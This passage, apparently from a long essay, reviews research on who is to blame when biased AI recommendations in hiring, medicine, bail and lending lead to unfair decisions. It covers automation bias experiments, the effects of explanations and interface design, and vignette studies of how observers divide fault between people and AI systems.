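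Daniel Tigard goes further and denies that there is a gap. He argues that if neither a machine nor any human is a fitting target for blame, then no blame is missing and it is a mistake to demand a culprit. This is a reasonable answer to someone who only wants a person to punish, but it is less satisfying to an applicant who suspects that the company never looked for anyone at fault. An employer should investigate before it says "nobody was at fault", and it should be able to show the applicant what it found.

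### An old problem in organisations

Companies and government departments spread fault over many people long before they used AI. In the hiring example, a data scientist chose what the tool should predict, a salesman left out a caveat, a buyer trusted him and a manager set the recruiter's deadline. Each can blame the others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace this "problem of many hands" to work by Dennis Thompson in 1980 and Mark Bovens in 1998, and they reject Matthias's idea that learning machines created the responsibility gap. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, likewise argue that the debate repeats older disagreements about responsibility, particularly over how much reactions such as resentment matter.

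Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI to older technology such as bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took proper precautions, and society accepts this if engineers have made the risk as low as they feasibly can. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci find the comparison hasty because engineers broadly agree on how to build bridges carefully, while people still disagree about how to use AI carefully. Nobody can yet say, then, that everyone involved in using an AI system took proper precautions.

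Software can make the old problem easier in one respect, because its recommendations can be tested for bias. If ten managers each read 40 applications and each slightly favoured group A, it would be very hard to show who had done what, and none of them could repeat their decisions under test conditions. With a software tool, an employer can run the same applications again with the career breaks removed and see what changes. This gives better evidence than human judgement alone, provided that somebody has access to it and wants to use it.

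Another many-hands problem begins long before an employer buys the tool. If poor schools and past discrimination have left fewer members of group B with a qualification the job needs, even a perfect test of ability will select fewer of them. Selbst points out that US discrimination law focuses on fault in the employer's choices, and that the business-necessity defence keeps it from holding each employer responsible for inequality that built up over centuries. Perhaps no living person deserves the blame for all of that inequality. But it is a poor excuse for penalising career breaks, because the employer can stop doing so without losing accuracy.

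### Could some gaps be welcome?

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are worth having, though most writers treat them as a problem to solve. He is concerned with *tragic choices*, in which someone has two serious obligations and can't meet both. For example, a doctor has an 80-year-old patient and a 50-year-old patient, and the time and equipment to save only one. Whichever she chooses, she may feel for the rest of her life that she failed the other.

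According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, by handing the decision to someone else, or by deciding and living with the guilt. Giving the decision to another person moves the burden to them, but giving it to a machine might remove some of the burden because the machine feels no guilt. This works only if people don't then insist on finding a human to blame. He says that these responsibility gaps are welcome only sometimes, and that some machines could make tragic choices harder.

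Little of this applies to the hiring example. Turning down a good candidate because there is only one vacancy is unpleasant, but it usually breaks no obligation to her. Rejecting her unfairly does break one, and the employer could have avoided that by choosing the version of the tool that ignored career breaks. Danaher's argument is more persuasive for a program that allocates scarce ventilators. Even there, it supports relieving the doctor at the bedside of blame, but not the officials who decided what the program should count. If they chose a poor measure of need, such as past medical spending, they made an avoidable mistake.

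### Once the risk is common knowledge

When Matthias wrote in 2004, a company could plausibly say it had never heard of a biased algorithm, but few can say so now. Many of the New Jersey employers in the Rutgers survey accepted that AI hiring tools might be unfair. An employer that recognises this risk and doesn't test its tool is negligent in the everyday sense. This applies even more strongly to a company whose business is building such tools.

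Selbst thinks courts might again be able to find people at fault as they become familiar with a tool. Staff at Duke University's hospitals developed a feel for how a sepsis-detection program behaved over time, and he thinks courts could eventually treat such knowledge as part of reasonable care. But he notes that makers keep their products' failures secret, that tools trained on local data fail in different ways, and that the technology may change before courts adapt. Secrecy is a choice, though, and a maker that hides bad test results can't fairly claim that nobody could have known about the problem.

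The common knowledge that hiring tools are often biased changes less for the recruiter. Even if she has read about this bias, she doesn't know which of the ten recommendations in front of her is wrong. If she rejected the tool's advice at random, she would probably treat some applicants more unfairly. The general warning gives her little more than a reason to ask questions and look harder at odd results.

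A smaller gap remains even when everyone is conscientious. Suppose five of the 400 applicants have the same uncommon disability, and the tool recommends none of them. It recommended 22.5% of applicants overall, so five people chosen at random would all miss out about 28% of the time. The employer could check its figures and still have no good evidence of bias. A maker that pooled 20,000 applications from many employers might find 250 such applicants, which would be plenty to test for bias. But many applicants don't disclose a disability, and some contracts may not let the maker see the results. Unless somebody collects that information, a tool could go on rejecting these applicants for years without anyone being able to tell.

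## Whether users can notice and correct a biased recommendation

Blaming a user for following a biased recommendation assumes that she could have noticed something was wrong and overruled the tool in a way that made the outcome fairer. Researchers have tested whether people can do this, usually by giving deliberately biased advice to recruiters, bankers, doctors or members of the public.

### Automation bias and selective reliance

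*Automation bias* is relying too readily on an automated system. It can lead a user to accept a bad recommendation, or to miss something important because the system didn't point it out. For example, a recruiter might interview a weak applicant because the tool recommended him, or never open a strong application because the tool didn't recommend it.

*Selective reliance* means following advice that fits one's existing beliefs and overruling advice that doesn't. A recruiter who doubts that mothers make good managers might accept the tool's rejections of women without a second look but question it when it recommends them. Some people also show *algorithm aversion*, a general reluctance to follow a machine's advice even when it is good.

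The difference affects how much a user is to blame. A user with automation bias has hardly used her own judgement, and if her employer arranged the work so that almost anyone would do the same, she has a partial excuse. A user who relies selectively has shown, by overriding some recommendations, that she was free to disagree. Her record may look better, though, because an auditor could mistake those overrides for careful review.

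### When users know that the tool discriminates

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues made the bias very easy to notice. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Another 528 people had already played the part of applicants. These people had added up numbers for five minutes, and had been given some money and decided how much of it to pay back. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. To encourage good choices, the researchers paid each professional according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

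About a third of the professionals decided without a program, and the rest saw grades from one of two. The "fair" program ignored sex and nationality, while the "generic" one used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told people which program they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed the marks each applicant gained or lost for being a man or a woman.

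Professionals followed the generic, discriminatory program as much as the fair one, but neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Still, this was enough to change who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair program treated men and women about equally, and those with the generic program discriminated against women. The fair program did not remove bias based on nationality.

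The Commission's own summaries emphasise different parts of this result. Of two EU Policy Lab publications, *Fair decision making* (2024) says that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) says that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. Both can be true, because people who mostly ignore a tool can still, as a group, pass on some of its bias.

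The professionals may have understood the problem and followed the program anyway to earn more. The generic program predicted performance better than the fair one (about 91% accuracy against 85%, on a measure that probably overstates both), and most participants would have earned more by always following whichever program they had. In interviews with 13 of them, people said they represented their employer's point of view, and they showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. A real recruiter has similar loyalties, but she is also subject to discrimination law, and the work she hires for goes beyond the five minutes of arithmetic used in the study.

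The evidence for selective reliance is weaker than Gaudeul and colleagues imply. They conclude that people overrode the fair program to suit their own discriminatory preferences. Those preferences did affect people's choices, but no more strongly with a program than without one. The professionals seem to have applied their usual prejudices, rather than using the advice to excuse them.

This experiment undermines ignorance as a general excuse. People who have read a warning and can see the marks for sex on the screen know enough to be at least partly to blame if they go along with them. The experiment also shows that an employer can't protect applicants just by telling its staff that a tool may discriminate.

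### When nobody tells them

Most users get no such warning. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by the University of Washington, tested 528 Americans recruited online. In each task, participants had four minutes to read five CVs for a job, such as nurse practitioner or housekeeper, and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were men with similar qualifications, two of them White and two Black, Hispanic or Asian. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, which helped the researchers discard answers from people who weren't paying attention.

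Participants did one task without advice and then saw simulated AI recommendations. Some recommendations were unbiased. Others were moderately biased, at rates the researchers had measured in real language models, or severely biased, with both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

Participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates when they had no AI advice or even-handed advice. When severely biased advice for a high-status job favoured either group, participants favoured the same group about 90% of the time. They followed moderately biased advice even more closely. For high-status jobs, for example, that advice favoured White candidates about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time.

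For the 90% figure, "favouring" White candidates meant choosing two of them and one other person, so anyone who accepted both recommendations and added a third candidate counted. The candidates were equally good, so a participant who used the advice to break a tie did not make a bad choice. People might have resisted more if the tool had passed over someone clearly better. The participants were not professional recruiters.

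Participants also could not have detected the bias from a single task, and each saw severely biased advice only once. If a fair tool picked two of four equally good candidates at random, both would come from the same group a third of the time. A person who saw two White names recommended therefore had no good reason to suspect the tool. The researchers could see the effect easily because they had all 1,526 usable tasks.

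Scepticism protected people against some biases much more than others. Among participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, severe bias that matched the stereotype, such as favouring White candidates for high-status jobs, changed choices by an average of 4 percentage points, while severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49 points. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people guard mainly against the prejudices they have heard about.

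A user who looks only for those familiar prejudices could miss others, because software doesn't always have the same ones. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on mirrored statements about work in 12 languages and collected 43,200 responses. All ten models leaned towards female managers and older workers, and towards the view that people with employment gaps are equally capable, which is the opposite of the bias in the hiring example. The responses were opinions rather than decisions about applicants, so they may not predict how the same models would rank CVs.

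*When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) gave people a much better chance to spot a pattern. Its 294 participants played hiring managers and chose between two candidates 60 times, first 20 times alone, then 20 times with recommendations from an AI tool, then 20 times alone again. In 14 of the middle 20 choices, the candidates were a man and a woman with similar qualifications, and the tool recommended the same sex all 14 times. A fair tool choosing between evenly matched candidates would do that about once in 8,000 runs.

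Participants followed the advice about 70% of the time when the candidates were comparable. Only eight mentioned systematic bias when asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything about the tool. The question was optional, so others may have noticed the bias without reporting it. But 51 people offered mistaken theories about how the tool worked, such as that it based its recommendations on education or tended to pick the candidate on the left.

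The tool also influenced choices that participants made after they stopped using it. Those who had received recommendations without explanations shifted towards the sex that the tool had favoured. This result needs to be replicated, because only 130 participants saw pairs of equally qualified candidates both before and after using the tool, in groups of 31 to 37. If it is replicated, a recruiter could carry a tool's bias into later decisions that are recorded as hers alone.

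Blaming people for missing a pattern that almost nobody reports seeing would be harsh. Aylin Caliskan, who worked on the Washington experiment, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people have agency and should keep thinking critically. But she did not want to "place all the responsibility on people using AI". She said the scientists who build these systems know the risks and need to reduce the bias.

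### Do explanations help users see the bias?

An explanation meant to show users why a tool recommended someone can instead hide the tool's bias. Kuhl and Bush gave about half of their participants a short explanation with each recommendation, for instance that the tool would have chosen the other candidate if her education score had been higher. For the pairs of interest, the program chose by sex, then looked for a category in which the losing candidate had scored lower and gave that as the reason.

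People who saw these explanations followed the advice about as often as people who didn't, but their later unaided choices moved against the sex the tool had favoured. This replaced one bias with another instead of correcting it. The researchers suggest that the explanations may have provoked people into resisting the tool, perhaps without realising it.

An honest explanation might work better. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested one on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause in each case. Without AI, they were right about 73% of the time. A standard AI model raised their accuracy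 by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if they also saw a heatmap of the X-ray areas the model had relied on.

The team had also built biased models. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Another overestimated the likelihood of heart failure in patients with obesity, according to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*. When the clinicians used these models without explanations, their accuracy fell by 11.3 points, to about 62%, mostly because they diagnosed conditions that patients did not have.

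The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted features such as low bone density instead of the lungs. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team considered these explanations obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the models. Clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small improvement over having no explanation was not statistically significant.

This failure was visible in a single case, because the clinicians had the X-ray and the patient's history, and the heatmap showed that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image. They have less of an excuse than the recruiter. But they were answering a web survey, not treating patients, and may not have known how to read a heatmap. Jabbour noted that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. The 11-point drop is also an average, and plenty of clinicians reached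 the right answer despite the tool, so a court couldn't conclude from the drop that no reasonable doctor would have noticed the failure.

Explanations may add little even when the tool is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. The AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an explanation brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

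### Users who did correct a tool

The best evidence that users can reduce bias comes from the child welfare staff in Allegheny County, who see an algorithm's risk score for each report and decide whether to investigate. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) analysed four years of these decisions and interviewed the staff. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20%, but the workers' decisions reduced it to 9%.

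The workers said they judged each family's situation as a whole and adjusted for the algorithm's mistakes. They had advantages over the people in the experiments, because they knew what the caller had reported, had used the same tool for years, and could decide against its score. Participants in the Washington experiment had only four minutes and had never seen the tool before.

A smaller racial gap doesn't show that each decision was right. Nobody knows what would have happened to a family if the worker had decided differently, and one county's staff may not be typical. Wilson and colleagues note that earlier studies had mixed results on whether people reduce or amplify a tool's bias. They also cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias.

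Recruiters may be losing the experience they need to make such corrections. In their interviews, Surati and colleagues found signs that using generative AI was eroding recruiters' skills, particularly among junior staff. An employer that wants its recruiters to catch the tool's mistakes may therefore have to keep giving them some applications to assess without it.

### What helps

One remedy is to make users decide before they see the advice. A recruiter who has already written down "interview" has something to compare with the tool's "reject". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar methods, one of which made people wait for the advice. As a group, the methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people rated the most effective designs worst. The experiment tested wrong advice in general, not biased advice. Deciding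 first also can't help much if the recruiter shares the tool's bias.

Judging applications before seeing the tool's recommendations also takes time. If the recruiter had to do this for all 400, there would be little point in buying the software. The employer could instead pick 40 at random for her to judge first, which would take four hours at six minutes each. The employer would then know how often she and the tool disagreed, and could look into the reasons.

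Warnings about error rates are cheaper but less reliable. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found that people's trust depends on both the accuracy they are told about and the accuracy they observe. Recruiters observe very little of a system's accuracy because they almost never find out how a rejected applicant would have done. The professionals in the Commission's experiment complained about this lack of feedback and wanted more guidance on when to override a recommendation.

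An overall error rate can also hide bias. Suppose a tool is wrong for 5% of men and 30% of women. If four-fifths of the applicants are men, its overall error rate is 10%, which sounds reassuring. It would be more useful to warn the recruiter that the tool underrates people with career breaks and to tell her to read those applications herself. The Commission's warning was much vaguer about what to do, so its failure doesn't show that a specific instruction would fail too.

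The evidence for bias training is limited. Some of Wilson and colleagues' participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test, which employers often use in unconscious bias training, times how quickly people link groups with ideas such as high status. Participants who took it first chose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job about 13% more often. But none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, and participants' test scores did not predict their choices. Part of the change was a lower preference for Asian candidates in low-status jobs, which is less stereotypical but no fairer to the candidates.

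Changing the wording of the advice may do more. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of eight calls to an imaginary crisis line. Each summary described a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers varied the man's race and religion at random. They also trained a language model to suggest the police more often for Black or Muslim men.

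Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed significant bias. When the biased model gave instructions, such as to call the police, clinicians had 1.54 times the odds of calling the police for a Black man as for a white man. At that ratio, if they called the police for 40% of white men, they would do so for about 51% of Black men. The effect on non-experts was almost the same, and both groups also called the police more often for Muslim men. But when the same model only flagged a "risk of violence" in a call, neither group showed significant bias.

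A flag leaves users to decide what to do about it, which may be why it misleads them less than an instruction does. A hiring tool, for example, could show "three years since last job" instead of "reject". But for clinicians who saw flags, the plausible range for the effect of race ran from 0.76 to 1.65, so the experiment can't rule out an effect as large as the one from instructions. Non-experts also paid little attention to flags from the unbiased model, so flags may protect people from a bad tool partly because people are less influenced by flags even when the tool is good.

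### What overrides do to the totals

A user can overrule a tool often without correcting its bias. In the hiring example, the tool recommended 60 of the 200 applicants from group A and 30 of the 200 from group B. If the recruiter rejects one recommended person in ten, more or less at random, 54 people from group A and 27 from group B remain. Her nine overrides look like independent judgement, but group B's selection rate is still half of group A's, at 13.5% compared with 27%.

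Adding rejected applicants at random helps a little, because the tool rejected more people from group B. If the recruiter adds one in ten of the rejected applicants, she adds 14 people from group A and 17 from group B. The totals become 74 and 47, and the ratio rises to 0.64. To reach the four-fifths mark this way, she would have to add about 96 people, more than the tool recommended.

Overrides work much better when they target the cause. Suppose 50 rejected applicants have career breaks, and the recruiter spends five hours reading their applications. She finds 28 people worth interviewing, four from group A and 24 from group B, which brings the totals to 64 and 54 and the ratio to 0.84. She has applied the same test to everyone and doesn't need to know anyone's group. But she does need to know that career breaks are the problem, which she would usually have to learn from her employer or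 the tool's maker. Once either of them knows, fixing the tool would be simpler.

Selective reliance on a biased tool can make the result worse. Suppose the tool recommends 60 people from group A and 30 from group B. If a recruiter accepts everyone recommended from group A but rejects one in five from group B, the totals are 60 and 24, and the ratio of B to A falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Her decisions have widened the gap that the tool's bias created.

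### What one user can see

Some failures are visible in a single case. A recruiter can see that the tool has misread a date, that a summary contradicts the interview transcript, or that the tool has recommended rejecting an excellent applicant. She can also see that a stated reason is discriminatory or irrelevant, as the clinicians could have when the heatmap highlighted bones. To catch any of these, she needs the original documents and time to read them.

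Other failures are visible only across many recommendations. An applicant who loses a few points for a career break looks like any other applicant who narrowly missed the cut. If a tool makes more mistakes about women than about men, no single mistake reveals the pattern, because it could have happened to anyone. Even a recruiter who knew each applicant's group and kept a careful count would need about 120 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gap between rates of 30% and 15%.

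Kuhl and Bush's tool was so biased that a careful observer could have noticed within 14 comparisons, but hardly any participants reported noticing. They weren't keeping count of the tool's recommendations, and nobody had told them what to count, but an employer can use a program to do this.

The employer can also count the recruiter's own overrides. If she reverses the tool's rejections more often for applicants from group A than for similar applicants from group B, she is unlikely to notice, for the same reason she doesn't notice the tool's bias. The EU Policy Lab recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. A recruiter who gets such a report every month and doesn't change how she decides can no longer claim she couldn't have known about the bias.

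## Whether relying on AI moves blame onto the user or away

Critics of AI advice worry that when a biased decision comes to light, users will either shift the blame to the AI or take too much of it themselves. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) warns that people may follow a computer's advice to minimise their own responsibility, which works only if others accept the excuse. The other worry is that the user will become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system she hardly controlled.

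Both worries are predictions about how onlookers assign blame, so researchers can test them. In a typical experiment, participants read a *vignette*, a short invented story about a decision that went wrong, and then say who was at fault. Different groups read versions that differ in one detail, such as whether the adviser was a person or a program. Some results support the first worry, some the second, and some neither.

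### A racially biased bail decision

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery asked 130 jury-eligible Americans about a judge's bail decision. In the story, police arrest a 26-year-old Black man for assault and battery. An adviser rates him as high-risk and recommends bail of $40,000, although $5,000 would arguably have been more usual. The judge sets the recommended amount. The man can't pay and spends a significant time in jail before the charges are dropped. Researchers later audit the court and conclude that the decision possibly resulted from racial bias.

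The adviser was an AI system for half of the participants and a human expert with an equally good record for the other half. Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the judge) to 100 (definitely the adviser). The average rating was 37.6 with the AI adviser and 46.8 with the human one, and only the second was statistically indistinguishable from an even split. If the ratings are read as shares of the fault, the judge got about 62% with an AI adviser and 53% with a human one.

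Avery calls this "fumble bias", because the human seems to drop something that the machine has handed over. In both versions of the story, the judge was ultimately responsible, had to review every case and could treat the recommendation as only one factor. A judge with that authority might have asked why the figure was eight times the usual one. This could justify putting most of the fault on the judge, but it doesn't explain why the judge's share was larger with an AI adviser, since the judge did the same thing in both versions.

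Avery's explanation is that people look for someone capable of moral wrongdoing. Participants rated the AI's moral capacity at about 18 out of 100, compared with 50 for the human expert and 63 for the judge. Those rated higher also tended to be assigned more of the fault, though the link was weak.

In a second test, 80 other people read the story with the AI adviser, and some of them also read a passage about why such handovers fail. On average, people put 38.3% of the fault on the judge without the passage and 49.4% with it. Besides learning about automation bias, however, those who read the passage learned that hardly any judge would have caught the mistake and that this judge had no way of finding out whether the AI was right. It is rather surprising that they still put about half of the fault on the judge. Their answers also varied more, and Avery suggests that some of them may have blamed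 the judge more after learning that people handle such handovers badly.

Avery's experiments on car accidents gave much more lopsided results. In each story a self-driving car told its driver to take over, and the car later crashed. Three groups of 30 people divided the fault between the driver and either the AI, its developers or the company that built it. The averages were 12.5, 12.5 and 15.4, where lower numbers mean more blame for the driver, so people blamed the driver heavily even when they could blame the maker instead. In many of the stories, though, the driver had been at the wheel for ten minutes or more, and in one for an hour, so blaming the driver for those crashes is reasonable. When the crash came moments after a handover in heavy rain, the averages rose to between 27 and 36, so people made some allowance for a driver who had no time to react.

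Another 35 people answered separate questions about fault, blame, legal liability and several kinds of cause. The average answers ranged only from 23 to 29. Jurors may not distinguish between blame and liability as carefully as lawyers and philosophers do.

### Sharing responsibility with an AI teammate

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* reports four lending experiments, with 1,801 participants in total, in which the AI was a teammate rather than an adviser. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. An audit then found that the team had made a mistake but did not identify which member had made it. In two experiments, the bank had received complaints of discriminatory lending. In the others, the team had lent people more than they could repay, falsified their financial information or put the wrong file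 numbers on applications.

Participants divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100 and gave the human employee about 10 points more when the employee was paired with AI than with a colleague. For discriminatory lending by somebody else, for example, the averages were 64 with AI and 55 with a colleague.

Participants who imagined being the employee also took more of the blame when their teammate was an AI. In the first experiment, they gave themselves 48 points with an AI teammate and 41 with a human one, so even with AI they took slightly less than half of the blame.

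The researchers think people see AI as less free to choose than a human worker. In the experiment that measured this, perceived freedom accounted for a little under half of the effect. People also thought the AI had less of a mind, but this did not explain how they divided responsibility.

The scale in these experiments ran from the employee to her teammate, so participants could not choose the bank's managers or the software company. Yet if people excuse a program because it only does what somebody set it up to do, the natural person to blame is whoever set it up. The results show that people would rather blame a human worker than a machine, but not whether they would rather blame the worker or her employer. The researchers also didn't register their plans in advance, a step that would have made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

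### Compared with deciding alone

Avery and the lending researchers compared AI with a human adviser or teammate. Someone who suspects a recruiter of hiding behind her software would instead compare the blame she receives with the blame she would have received for making the same decision alone.

*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2022) describes experiments using scenarios from courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare in which the outcome suggested that the decision was biased. Participants held the human less responsible when an AI system had contributed to the decision, even though they expected algorithms to be fairly inaccurate in these fields. Advice from a human reduced responsibility by about as much, so a biased recruiter could avoid about as much blame by asking a colleague as by using AI.

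People can also hold drivers less responsible when an AI assists them. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, gave 746 people stories about a car with an AI assistant that warned the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. After a crash, people rated the driver's responsibility 28 points lower on a 200-point scale if the assistant had been active than if it had not. They rated the assistant's responsibility 47 points higher, though still well below the driver's. They gave these ratings even though they described the assistant as a tool.

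Longin and colleagues then repeated the test on 194 people with a warning system that did not use AI, and concluded that such a system does not reduce the driver's responsibility. But the driver's responsibility rating still fell by an average of 17 points, although the drop was not significant in the main analysis. The evidence that assistance reduces the driver's responsibility is therefore stronger than the evidence that only AI assistance does.

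US survey experiments from 2021 and 2022 found that advice from a computer program did not reduce the blame people placed on judges. Participants read about a judge who put a repeat drunk driver on probation. The driver then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. Depending on the version, the judge had decided alone or had received advice from a program, a probation officer or both. Among the first 2,765 participants, a judge who had followed a program's advice to grant probation got about 9 points more blame out of 100 than one who had decided alone. A judge who had rejected a program's advice to imprison the man got about 6 points more. Whether the advice came from the program or the probation officer made no significant difference.

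These effects are small, and neither was statistically significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with another 1,423 people. But nothing in the results suggests that judges can escape blame by saying they followed the program. Participants who thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgement also blamed the judge more for following the program, which they seem to have seen as a failure to do the job.

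### Bias or an ordinary mistake

The MIT experiments and the drunk-driving experiments made the same basic comparison but got different results, perhaps partly because they involved different kinds of harm. When a recruiter working alone rejects a well-qualified Black applicant, people may suspect that she is prejudiced, but a program's recommendation to reject the applicant offers a more innocent explanation. Nobody suspects the judge in the drunk-driving story of a bad motive, so there is no such suspicion for a recommendation to remove, and following it may just look lazy.

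This is only a guess, because the two sets of experiments differed in other ways too. It fits how people judge discrimination, which depends heavily on what they think the discriminator wanted. If it is right, AI advice protects a prejudiced recruiter from blame more than a merely careless one, when the prejudiced recruiter should be protected less.

The kind of harm seems to matter less when an AI teammate is compared with a human one. In the lending experiments, outside observers gave the employee 9 points more for discrimination when her teammate was an AI rather than a human, and 11 to 14 points more for falsified information and filing errors. The effects were roughly the same size, although the figures come from separate experiments.

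### Shares and amounts of blame

The MIT and Avery results still seem to conflict. In the MIT experiments, AI advice and human advice relieved the decision-maker of blame about equally, but Avery found that the judge fared worse with AI. Both could be true, because a person can bear a larger share of the blame without being blamed more.

Suppose people can give each party up to 10 points of blame for a biased bail decision. A judge who decided alone gets 8 points. With a human adviser, the judge and the adviser get 5 points each. With an AI adviser, the judge gets 5 points and the AI gets 3. The judge's blame falls by 3 points with either adviser, which matches the MIT result. But on Avery's scale, the adviser's share of the blame would be 50 for the human and 37.5 for the AI, which is close to what he found. The judge's share is larger with the AI because people blame the AI less than they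 blame the human adviser.

Whether a person's share of the blame or the amount matters more depends on the decision being made. A court dividing damages between several defendants cares about shares, while a recruiter whose manager is deciding whether to sack her will care more about the amount.

Lima and colleagues measured how much blame people assigned by asking separately about the AI system, its developer and its "user", meaning the company or hospital that deployed it. Nobody in their stories reviewed the AI's decisions. In one story, a technology firm's system rejects a job applicant called Taylor. In another, a hospital's system classes Taylor as a non-urgent patient despite symptoms of a heart attack, and in some versions she dies while waiting.

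Participants who thought the machine was to blame gave its developer slightly more blame than others did, so participants were not dividing up a fixed amount of blame. The developer's blame rose most when the system gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, while the hospital's rose most when the patient died. The researchers suggest that people were responding to what each party controlled, since the developer influences how the system decides and the hospital influences how much harm a bad decision can do.

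About one in six of the participants whose explanations the researchers analysed rejected the idea of blaming a machine. This is a problem for experiments that make people divide the fault between a human and an AI system, because someone who thinks software can't be at fault has to put all of it on the human, however little the human did wrong.

A small difference in how responsible people seem may not change how others treat them. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports that people held decision-makers slightly less responsible for following a human's advice than for following an AI's. The gap was about 2.6 points out of 100 when the advice was to be generous. But when people could punish selfish decision-makers, they did not punish those who had followed a human's advice any less. These experiments concerned selfishness rather than bias, so they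 are only indirect evidence here.

Blame also depends on who carries out the decision. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) used stories in which either a human told an AI system to make money or the AI told the human to. The one who received the instruction then decided to hack bank accounts. Participants blamed the one who did the hacking more than the one who gave the instruction. A recruiter who clicks "reject" may therefore attract more blame than one whose software sends the rejections itself, even though the second recruiter has done even less to protect the applicants. But hacking is an obvious crime, and people may react differently to a routine rejection that turns out to be biased.

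### Are people less angry when software discriminates?

Employers might face less anger over discriminatory hiring if they let a program make the decision. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested this in eight studies of hiring that discriminated by gender, reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. Bigman and colleagues attribute the difference to people not seeing a machine as motivated to keep women out.

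Some people were more outraged by a story about a discriminatory hiring algorithm when its creators seemed to have a motive, because they were male programmers at a company known for sexism. But among more than 150 technology workers in Norway, those who said they knew more about AI were less outraged by the discrimination.

Bigman and colleagues also found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm discriminated than when an employee did. This could be a serious problem for a rejected applicant who claims disparate impact. Such a claim does not require a prejudiced motive, so a juror who excused the company because its algorithm had none would be applying the wrong test. But companies also get less credit when an algorithm reduces gender inequality than when their employees do.

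Later results cast some doubt on this picture. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) found in four studies with 1,252 people that participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Yochanan Bigman worked on both projects, so the disagreement is not simply between rival research groups. Perhaps some people assume algorithms are neutral, while others assume they reflect their makers' prejudices.

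*Blame the Bot?* reports an intermediate result for racial bias. People held humans more accountable than AI, but they shifted some of the blame to those who had trained it. This is better for rejected applicants than a simple outrage deficit, because people still hold someone responsible for the program. Lower blame for the software therefore doesn't necessarily mean lower blame for everyone involved.

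Organisations that publicly blame their software don't always escape blame themselves. In December 2020, Stanford's medical centre included only seven of its more than 1,300 resident physicians on its first list for COVID-19 vaccines, though the list did include some administrators and people working from home. The leadership apologised and blamed a "very complex" algorithm. At least 100 residents protested. They chanted "Algorithm sucks", and some held signs reading "We don't trust them", so they blamed the algorithm without excusing the people who had relied on it.

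### Mock jurors and doctors

A doctor's decision, unlike a recruiter's, can usually be compared with an accepted standard of care, which is very important in medical malpractice law. Mock jurors seem to treat AI advice partly as evidence about that standard.

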